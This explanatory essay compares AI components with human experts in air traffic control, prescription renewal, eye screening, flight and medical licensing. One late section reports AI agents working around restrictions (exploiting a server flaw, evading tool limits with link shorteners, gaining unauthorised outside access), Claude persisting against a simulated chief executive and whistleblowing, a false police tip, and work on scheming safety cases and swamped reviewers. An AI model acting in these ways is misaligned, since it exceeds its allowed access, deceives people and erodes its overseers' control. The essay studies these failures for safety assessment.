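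Project Bluebird, run by the British air traffic company NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, assesses software the way NATS assesses its trainees. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course with about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, rebuilt these exercises in their own simulator. The software could practise on the training exercises, but its developers kept the three half-hour examination exercises hidden from it. Instructors watched each run and graded four competencies, and a certified assessor then decided whether each was satisfactory.

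The project tested two programs. Hawk follows rules drawn from interviews with controllers, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths. Neither learned its behaviour from data, so the trial is better evidence about the assessment method than about machine learning.

| Competency | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
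| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with neighbouring sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

Hawk failed on safety although it always kept aircraft the required five nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. The course requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more. The assessor found that Hawk failed to do this six times and gave one unsafe instruction.

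A count of failures would have missed all seven. Ninety minutes without a loss of separation is statistically compatible with as many as two losses an hour, so the clean record is almost no evidence of safety. The instructors learned more from the same 90 minutes by treating Hawk as a trainee and judging its technique. They could do this because controllers have long agreed on what good technique looks like.

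Comparing software with a human expert works only if instructors can grade the software fairly. Carvell and colleagues had at least seven instructors grade each of 19 runs, some performed by software and others by human trainees. The instructors' agreement was 0.64, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they were as consistent when grading software as when grading trainees. This consistency is good enough to guide developers, but individual grades vary enough to justify a separate assessor.

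The assessment left out two of the course's six competencies, communication and human factors. The software sent its instructions directly to the simulator, so it never had to notice that a pilot had misheard one. Even a human trainee who passes is only allowed to start advanced training, according to *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026).

Air traffic control does not meet the condition that cases be separate, because each aircraft restricts where the others can go. In the January test, Hawk let one aircraft miss its exit level by so much that the error affected two other sectors. Ensuring that aircraft will stay apart without further instructions reduces this problem, because it gives a human controller time to take over.

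### Renewing prescriptions

In January 2026 Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions, as long as it keeps to a contract. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The AI asks a patient about their health, looks up their prescriptions in a pharmacy database, and either recommends a renewal or refers the patient to a doctor.

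The job has unusually clear limits. The AI can't start a drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests. A doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has taken it before.

In the first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

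The 97% figure is more favorable but less useful. If each doctor independently approved 30% of unsafe renewals, a rule that accepts either doctor's approval would let through 51% of them (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3).

Utah has set explicit targets for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires doctors to check the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the AI must reach more than 98% agreement with them. Doctors check the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, they check only a random sample each month. The AI must hand over to a person any patient who asks for one or who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

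A good doctor might fail this test, which allows four disagreements in 250 requests. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as they agreed with each other. If doctors also agree with each other about 91% of the time on Legion's patients, a doctor in the AI's place would have about 22 disagreements. Legion's AI could therefore pass by being more predictable than a doctor without being safer. The state should give more weight to how much harm each disputed decision could do. Doctronic already rates its disputed cases this way, and has rated none of those it reported above "minor-to-moderate risk".

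About three months into the pilot, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about the AI acting alone, because doctors were still approving every request. Renewals also meet the condition on outcomes less well than the other conditions, because a patient who suffers a side effect may go to an emergency room that has never heard of Doctronic.

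Members of the medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news and called for the state to halt it (ABC News, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah instead approved three more pilots in October that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). In one, an AI will write first prescriptions for acne, initially with doctors checking them (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Acne is rarely dangerous, but a first prescription lacks the main protection of a renewal, which is that a doctor has already examined the patient and chosen the drug. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar, warned of this kind of "scope creep" in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

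### Screening eyes for diabetic damage

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye screening. In 2018 American regulators cleared the first AI system to do this screening without a doctor reading the images, and they have since cleared two more. The systems decide only who should see a specialist. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* notes that the first system's manufacturer accepts legal liability by contract, which is rare.

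Eye screening meets the conditions better than almost any other medical job. Each patient is a separate case, the disease usually develops slowly, and the next screening can often catch what the last one missed. England also requires the people who grade the images to detect more than 85% of disease that needs referral.

Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a test of eight commercial systems on 201,438 routine screening visits in London. Human graders recognised 96.4% of active cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, and the systems recognised between 95.8% and 99.5%. The systems recognised between 83.7% and 98.7% of all cases that needed referral, so at least one would have failed the standard for human graders. They raised false alarms on between 4.3% and 61.4% of healthy patients. In an earlier American test of seven systems, detection rates varied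 even more, from 51% to 86%. Regulators therefore have to approve products individually, because a good result for one is weak evidence about the others.

Comparing accuracy leaves out the patients whom no expert examines. In a trial with young people, everyone offered AI screening during a clinic visit completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye specialist went. Suppose 100 young people have the disease and the AI detects 87% of cases, as the first approved system did in its main trial with adults. If they completed screening at the same rates as in the trial with young people, the AI would find 87 of them, while a specialist who never made a mistake would find about 22.

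Health services have still been slow to adopt these systems. Automated analysis accounted for only about 2% of diabetic eye imaging in American insurance data, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025). In May 2026 the UK National Screening Committee opened a consultation on the evidence but did not recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026). The British studies mostly propose a cautious version, in which people grade every image the AI flags and a random sample of those it clears.

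### A machine in the second seat

Airlines could save money if one pilot slept on a long flight while the other flew with help from a machine. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, argues that this machine would have to behave more like a human copilot than like an autopilot. An autopilot only holds a course, while a copilot also talks on the radio, interprets the weather, watches the other pilot and helps in an evacuation. When conditions become difficult, an autopilot may disconnect without warning, whereas human pilots hand over control explicitly. Rushby thinks a machine copilot must at least hand over explicitly too, and must keep flying if nobody is ready to take over.

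Rushby's hardest requirement is that the machine handle disagreement with the pilot. In an emergency, a pilot is often fixed on a wrong idea, whereas most research on explaining AI decisions assumes a neutral listener who only needs to hear the reasons. The machine would have to work out what the pilot believes and why, and find an explanation that addresses the mistake. It would also have to accept correction, because sometimes the pilot is right.

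The Kegworth crash shows what this would involve. On 8 January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737, but the pilots thought the right engine was damaged. The shaking eased when they throttled the right engine back, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis, and they shut it down. About 20 minutes after the blade broke, the left engine failed on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and 47 of the 126 people on board died. A gauge had shown heavy vibration in the left engine, and some passengers had seen flames coming from it.

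A good colleague would have noticed which engine the pilots were shutting down and told them that the left engine was still vibrating even though the shaking had eased. There was time to say so, and a restart might have been possible. A machine that only repeated the gauge reading might not have helped, since the pilots already had the reading in front of them.

But letting the machine overrule the pilots would be a mistake unless it were clearly more reliable than they are. Suppose that pilots and machine each pick the wrong engine in 1% of failures, independently. In 10,000 failures, the machine would contradict the pilots 198 times and be right in half of those cases. Letting it decide would still result in 100 wrong shutdowns. If each disagreement instead led to a second look that found the right answer nine times out of ten, there would be about 21.

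European regulators have looked at a milder change, in which both pilots stay on board but one rests during the cruise. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that nobody could adequately show this to be as safe, with current cockpits, as having two pilots at the controls. The problems included a lone pilot falling ill, a resting pilot waking up groggy, and the loss of cross-checking.

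The copilot comparison helps list what the machine must do, but it is much less useful for estimating how often the machine will fail. The other three jobs come closer to meeting the conditions.

| Condition | Controlling a training sector | Renewing a prescription | Screening eyes | Acting as copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear limits | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human performance measured | Through instructors' grades | Mostly as agreement between doctors | Yes | Mostly in simulators |
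| Separate cases | No | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Outcomes known | Within minutes | Slowly, if at all | At later examinations | Usually by the end of the flight |
| Time to object | Minutes, if separation is ensured | Often days | Often months | Sometimes only seconds |
| One error survivable | Usually | Usually | Usually | Not always |

### Authority in stages

A junior doctor starts by treating patients under supervision, then handles routine cases alone and later harder ones. A medical board can restrict or revoke a doctor's licence after serious failures. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes licensing medical AI in much the same way. According to a summary by Penn LDI, a health economics institute, an AI system would pass examinations and then complete a "residency" in an accredited health system. Its licence would define what it may do, for which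 patients and with how much independence. A digital licensing board could put the system on probation, demand changes or revoke its licence.

A similar proposal from 2026, by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, sets the examination's pass mark at the median score of recent human candidates. Bergman told Penn LDI that the licence would cover one setting and need renewal every year or two. These limits are sensible because a system's errors depend on its patients. The examination is the weakest part of both plans, since software can pass without the general skill that a pass indicates in a person.

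Supervised practice should begin only after the component has handled past cases with known outcomes about as well as the people who do the job. Those cases should include many from groups for whom an error would be dangerous. Reviewers should record their own decisions before they see the component's, at least in a sample of cases.

Before the component acts alone, its record should establish an upper limit on its rate of dangerous errors. If Legion's first two stages, which cover 1,250 requests, produce no dangerous errors, we can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about one in 420. Whether that is good enough depends on how often doctors make dangerous renewals, which Utah's targets don't take into account. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* gives Doctronic's first stage as 250 patients, little more than one per drug, but some press reports describe 250 per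 class of drug, which would be a much stronger test.

Each extension to new drugs or patients needs its own evidence. A doctor who renews blood pressure prescriptions well has probably learned things that help with first prescriptions, but an AI component may not have. The number of patients should also grow gradually. A hospital promotes trainees one at a time, so a mistaken promotion affects one doctor's patients. If a state mistakenly expands an AI component's role, it may expose every patient who uses the component to that mistake on the same day.

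Checks have to continue after the component starts acting alone, but they can be slow to reveal a problem. Doctronic plans to check 10% of cases in its second phase. Suppose its AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Reviewers would see an average of one dangerous renewal a month, with a 37% chance of seeing none in any given month. They would need three months to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then about 30 patients would have received a dangerous renewal. Reports from pharmacists and emergency rooms could reveal the problem sooner.

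The operator should decide in advance which failures will reduce the component's authority. After one dangerous error, the operator should normally put all similar cases back under supervision until engineers understand the cause, because the component may repeat the error for every similar patient. Other cases can continue as before if the engineers have good reason to think the cause doesn't affect them. Utah's slides mention a small step of this kind, removing one drug from Doctronic's list.

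The comparison with trainees starts to fit less well when the system needs correcting. When a supervisor tells a junior doctor that she is too cautious, she adjusts and her earlier record still counts. Doctronic's AI declined to renew 28% of requests, and doctors thought 31% of those decisions were too cautious, which is almost 9% of all requests. The company says it can "tune the system" to approve more. But the old record came from a version that turned those patients away, so it doesn't show how safely the new version will decide which of them to approve. The new version should go back under supervision for at least the kinds of cases that the change affects.

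The threat of losing a licence makes a doctor more careful, but it can influence an AI component only through the company that builds it. Someone else must also be able to do the work if the component loses its licence. Bergman's example of where to use a licensed AI is a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors. Patients there have the most to gain from it, but a regulator who found a serious fault would have to choose between keeping the AI in place and leaving patients with little or no care.

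## Jobs that comparison with a human expert misrepresents

A rural clinic's AI would take over a doctor's job, and people know roughly how well doctors do it. For some other AI components, "as good as a skilled person" is either far too weak a requirement or almost meaningless. Engineers who compare such a component with a human expert may set the wrong target or overlook the main way it can do harm.

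### Flight controls and reactor shutdown

A flight-control computer moves the surfaces that steer an aircraft, and it processes at least ten inputs a second. British train drivers fail at one red signal in 43,000. An AI component with that failure rate in a flight-control computer would produce a wrong output about every 72 minutes.

Most of these wrong outputs would be harmless, because a correct one would follow a tenth of a second later. The dangerous failures are those that persist, such as when the component misreads a sensor and holds the nose down for ten seconds. A driver's error rate doesn't help estimate how often such failures would happen.

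A component as reliable as a human pilot may not be reliable enough to move an aircraft's control surfaces directly. Airlines let pilots fly by hand even though pilots make mistakes far more often than the one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures allows, but there is usually time to correct those mistakes. When a component controls the surfaces directly, there may not be time for anyone to step in.

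The gap is smaller for reactor shutdown but still large. SPAR-H's starting figure for an operator is about one failure in 90, while the original target for Sizewell B's shutdown software was one in 10,000.

For functions like these, engineers can often define what Bloomfield and Rushby call a viability domain, a region of operation in which the system stays safe. In a nuclear plant, limits on pressure, temperature, neutron flux and coolant flow define this region, so the protection system doesn't need a detailed model of the core. Suppose the coolant can heat up by at most 5°C a second and a shutdown takes four seconds to work. The protection system must then act at least 20°C below the temperature at which damage starts. An AI component could adjust the reactor's output within the limits, while the safety case would rest on the physics of heating and a simple shutdown mechanism.

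### Jobs that no person did

Airliners carry a system that detects an imminent collision and instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers designed the older version, TCAS, around particular scenarios. The newer one, ACAS X, uses weighted risk models developed through machine learning, according to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*.

The collision-avoidance systems in two aircraft exchange signals, so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other an instruction to descend. No pilot did this, so one could compare the system with an alert pilot only in its other task, looking out for other aircraft, which pilots have always done.

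On 1 July 2002, an air traffic controller told the crew of a Russian airliner over Überlingen, in southern Germany, to descend. Their collision-avoidance system then instructed them to climb, but they followed the controller. The airliner collided with a cargo plane whose crew were descending as their own system had instructed, and 71 people died. The system's instructions are reliable only if both crews follow them, so treating the controller and the system as two experts and asking which is usually right misses how the system works. International rules now require pilots to follow the system even when a controller disagrees.

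Engineers can judge a collision-avoidance system by comparing the risk with and without it, which doesn't require a human error rate. Suppose a simulation of a million close encounters produces 2,000 collisions without the system and 200 with it. The system reduces collisions by 90%. If 20 of the remaining 200 happened only because of its instructions, engineers should study those separately.

Other jobs are too fast for a person. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm that installed faulty code on 1 August 2012. Within 45 minutes the code sent more than four million orders to the market, about 1,500 a second, and the firm lost over $460 million. This was conventional software, but a learned component could fail just as fast.

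Comparing each order with a trader's order would fairly test whether the software picks good trades, but it would not measure how much damage the software can do before somebody stops it. Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. A supervisor who stopped the trading after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million, and an automatic halt at a loss of $5 million would have acted after about 30 seconds. For a component this fast, engineers should set a limit on the total damage and check that something can enforce it in time.

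### One flaw at a thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each employ an expert who handles 1,000 cases a year and makes a harmful error once in 10,000 cases. Together the experts average 100 harmful errors a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies, is the square root of 100, or 10.

Now suppose 1,000 copies of one model replace the experts. In an ordinary year they make only 50 harmful errors. But in one year out of 100, on average, a hidden flaw takes effect at every hospital and causes 5,000 more, so the long-run average is still 100 a year.

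| Harmful errors per year | 1,000 independent experts | 1,000 copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 |
| Ordinary year | 80 to 120 | 36 to 64 |
| Typical worst year in a century | about 125 | about 5,050 |
| Standard deviation | 10 | about 500 |

The flaw has a 90% chance of staying hidden for the first ten years. If it does, the copies will look twice as safe as the experts. When the flaw does appear, it may cause more than 50 times the harm of an average year, because 5,000 injured patients could fill every intensive-care bed in the country.

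Something similar happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty configuration update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. A software repair can reach every copy only if the copies still work well enough to receive it. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than 80 minutes, but many of the crashed computers couldn't download the repair, so staff had to fix them by hand.

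Human experts aren't fully independent either, since they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. If the yearly errors at each of *N* sites have a standard deviation *σ*, and any two sites have a correlation *ρ*, the standard deviation of the total is

*σ* × √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)*ρ*)

For the 1,000 experts, *σ* is about 0.32. A correlation of only 0.01 between experts would raise the standard deviation of the total from 10 to about 33. A profession that adopts a bad guideline can therefore have a very bad year too, though doctors adopt guidelines at different times and some ignore them.

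Copies also have an advantage, because reports from all of them concern the same model. The flaw would cause about 14 extra errors a day across the country, where one a week is normal, so anyone who saw all the reports would notice within days. A single hospital would see only one extra error every ten weeks and might attribute it to chance.

Before approving a widely used model, the regulator therefore needs to know how many sites one flaw could affect and how long it would last, as well as the average error rate. If the flaw arrives with an update, the vendor can install the update at ten hospitals first to catch it early. Within a month, the flaw would cause about four harmful errors there, with a 98% chance of at least one. This works only if the hospitals learn of errors quickly. Starting with a few hospitals doesn't help if an outside change, such as a drug company labelling its products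 in different units, triggers an old flaw everywhere at once. Using two different models, each in half the hospitals, would halve the number of hospitals affected, provided the models don't share the flaw.

### The rest of the job

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list of what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Such lists later became known as MABA-MABA, short for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts. A designer can use one to divide the tasks in a job between a person and a machine. This assumes that the machine can take over some tasks without changing the rest of the work, which researchers call the substitution myth.

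Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argued that lists of what people and machines each do better can't improve coordination between them. Automating some tasks changes how people do the rest and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They thought designers should ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

On 1 June 2009 an Air France airliner lost reliable speed readings over the Atlantic, and its autopilot disconnected. Autopilots had long done nearly all the flying at that altitude, so the pilots had little practice in flying by hand there. They let the aircraft stall and didn't recover, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the disconnection. A list of the tasks the autopilot had taken over would include holding a course and an altitude, but would leave out the practice the pilots lost as a result.

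Replacing an operator also removes any work that nobody listed as part of the job. In the imaginary plant, replacing the operator with an AI component that had its own sensor cut overfill accidents from one in 10,000 years to one in 50,000. Suppose serious gas leaks occur once a century, and the operator found 90% of them on a daily walk around the site. An automatic detector misses one in 100 of the leaks that the operator doesn't find.

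| Accidents per year | With the operator | With the AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Overfills | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Gas leaks | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.00011 | 0.00012 |

The AI component is five times as good at the listed task, yet the plant has become slightly more dangerous. If the original safety calculation didn't include the walks, it won't show the loss.

General-purpose models may be able to do some unlisted work, such as warning people. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports on an experiment in which Claude raised concerns about a new model that appeared to have failed a safety test. When a simulated version of Anthropic's chief executive rejected the concerns, Claude kept raising them and helped an employee blow the whistle. The researchers constructed this scenario, so it is weak evidence of what would happen at work. Warnings also have to be true. IANS's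 *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes an incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

Dekker and Woods's conclusion is too sweeping for jobs made up of separate cases. In the Swedish MASAI trial, software replaced one of two radiologists on most mammograms, with good results. But the trial supports their wider point, because it compared two complete screening programmes, so its results reflected any changes in how the radiologists worked. Comparing the software with a radiologist on old images would have missed those changes.

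Where a trial isn't possible, an employer can at least record what the current staff do for a few months, including everything that isn't in their job descriptions. Engineers can also widen the hazard analysis by using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which examines how people, organisations and equipment control one another. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how Jatho and colleagues applied it to a learned system for monitoring prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice, and found hazards in both that nobody had recognised. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) includes changes to pilots' tasks and qualifications among the new risks, and the European Union Agency for Railways warns that automation can make things worse if its developers ignore the people around it.

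### Agents that get around restrictions

Human error probabilities describe slips and misjudgements, such as reading the wrong gauge. They don't cover an operator who disables an alarm to finish a job sooner, and some failures of AI agents are more like that.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of case. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects. But working around a restriction is different from making a slip, and a model that does it once may do the same at the next restriction.

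The rate of such failures depends heavily on the situation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of the 43 runs in AISI's cybersecurity test, or about one in five.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training. The scan found four incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, or about one in 120 million transcripts. An earlier Anthropic search of only 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests had found three of the four, or one in 47,000. All four incidents came from cybersecurity tests built by the same partner, which had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, although the instructions described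 a simulation without internet access.

These figures don't measure exactly the same thing, and the models in both sets of tests ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. The low figure is still good evidence that serious incidents were rare across Anthropic's records as a whole, but it is of little use to someone who plans to give an agent internet access and a task it can finish only by breaking a rule.

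Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security, but also to "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task, rather than to chance. An agent can be dangerous without any long-term plan. In a risk report on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic judged that the model had no dangerous coherent goals but was willing to take some misaligned actions to complete its work.

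People also bend rules to get work done. A nurse may skip a barcode check because the scanner is slow, and hospitals respond with supervision and locked cabinets. Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* gives reasons why AI assistants might behave like humans. So it seems reasonable to oversee agents the way a company oversees employees, whose intentions it can't inspect either.

Google DeepMind used this comparison in a safety case about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. Its tests suggested that the model lacked this ability.

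Barrett and colleagues reviewed the argument and found the analogy weak. Bloomfield took part, so the review isn't fully independent of Bloomfield and Rushby's work. The reviewers found no case studies or detailed threat analysis behind the claim about people, and they gave three counterexamples. The Knight and CrowdStrike failures caused enormous losses without anyone hiding anything. The third example, the French bank Société Générale, is less convincing because the trader responsible concealed his positions with fictitious trades.

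They also list ways agents differ from employees. Agents can act faster and on a larger scale, and copies with the same weights can fail together. An agent may have more expertise in a narrow area than its reviewer. Each copy might have limited access to a company's network, while the copies together have nearly as much as an administrator. DeepMind's paper had already acknowledged several of these problems.

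Oversight can fail simply because there is too much work to review. Suppose a reviewer can check 50 changes a week to a company's software and catches 80% of the harmful ones she reads. If employees make 50 changes a week, one harmful change in five gets through. If agents make 5,000, she can read only 1% of them, and more than 99% of the harmful ones get through. Other AI models could check the rest, but they may overlook the same things.

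A security analysis suits these agents better than an error rate. Security teams ask what damage an employee could do with their access, whatever the motive. Engineers can ask the same about all copies of an agent together, remove access that the task doesn't need, and test the agent in situations where breaking a rule would help it succeed. They should also measure how often the reviewers catch planted violations while handling the real volume of work.

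### Suing, striking off and shame

A doctor who harms a patient can be sued or struck off the medical register, and will often be ashamed. These sanctions compensate the patient, remove dangerous doctors and give other doctors a reason to be careful. For an AI component, sanctions have to act on the companies that make and operate it.

Holding builders responsible for what they build is an old idea. Bloomfield and Rushby quote the Code of Hammurabi, which prescribed death for a builder whose badly built house collapsed and killed its owner. Modern companies pay damages instead, which may compensate victims better than suing an individual would, if the company has enough money.

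A vendor may not have enough money to pay for the harm if one flaw in its model affects 1,000 hospitals. Suppose each harmful error costs £100,000, the vendor has £50 million, and the flaw has a 1% chance of occurring each year. In an ordinary year, the model makes 50 harmful errors, and the vendor can pay the £5 million they cost. In a year with the flaw, it makes 5,050 errors costing £505 million, and the vendor goes bankrupt after paying about a tenth of that. Preventing the flaw would save the public an average of £5 million a year but the vendor only about £450,000, so a vendor that cared only about money wouldn't spend £1 million a year to prevent it. Independent experts don't create this problem, because each causes a small part of the harm and can insure against it. Lawmakers could require vendors to carry insurance for the whole £505 million, which would give the insurer a reason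 to inspect the model.

Liability also can't deter a company from taking a risk it hasn't noticed. Knight lost $460 million of its own money, far more than the $12 million American regulators later fined it for inadequate controls. The firm failed to prevent the loss even though it had a strong financial reason to do so.

The law must also divide responsibility between the maker and the operator. The hospital should pay if it uses an image-reading model on a type of scan that the vendor excluded, and the vendor should pay if the model fails on an approved type. A court can tell which case applies only if the vendor has defined the operating domain clearly and the hospital has kept records of what the model received.

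Withdrawing a model's approval serves the same purpose as striking off a doctor, but a doctor's shame is harder to replace. Shame makes a tired doctor recheck a dose even when nobody would trace the mistake. An engineer at the model's vendor may be just as conscientious, but she isn't there when the model sets the dose and may never hear of the patient.

One remedy is to make a named manager personally responsible for the component. For safety cases, however, Barrett and colleagues recommend naming the organisation as the author instead of individual employees, because a safety case needs harsh criticism and people find criticism uncomfortable. Fear of punishment can also lead people to hide mistakes that others could learn from. A company could combine the two ideas by taking legal responsibility itself and giving a named manager the authority to switch the component off.

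### Why the FAA rejects the word "copilot"

The FAA's AI roadmap includes the principle "Avoid Personification" and tells the industry to treat AI as an algorithm or a computer. The main reason is that people who talk about an AI as though it were a colleague may come to think it can bear responsibility itself. When automation takes over a person's task, responsibility moves from that person to the system's designer. The FAA holds the designer and the maintainer accountable, unless the law assigns responsibility to someone else.

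The other reason is that pilots need to understand how their automation works and fails. An AI component may do a task that a person could do, but it malfunctions differently. A pilot who thinks of it as a person may expect human mistakes or try to reason with it in an emergency. In the FAA's terms, AI therefore can't be a copilot or crew member, though it can do what an autopilot does. The roadmap even avoids referring to trust in AI.

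This conflicts with Rushby's view that a machine in the second seat would have to behave more like a copilot than an autopilot. The disagreement is partly about wording, because Rushby's requirements, such as handing over control explicitly and responding to a pilot's mistaken belief, can be written as system requirements, which is compatible with the FAA's principle. But the principle does rule out assuming that a machine that meets these requirements will also do everything else a copilot does.

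The advice fits a pedestrian detector or a collision-avoidance system well. It needs more care with a language model, because "just a system" may suggest a machine with a short list of modes and known malfunctions, and nobody can give pilots such a list for a general-purpose agent. If an agent has found ways around restrictions in testing, the manual should plainly describe this and the conditions in which it happened, even though the description will read more like a report on an employee than a list of faults.
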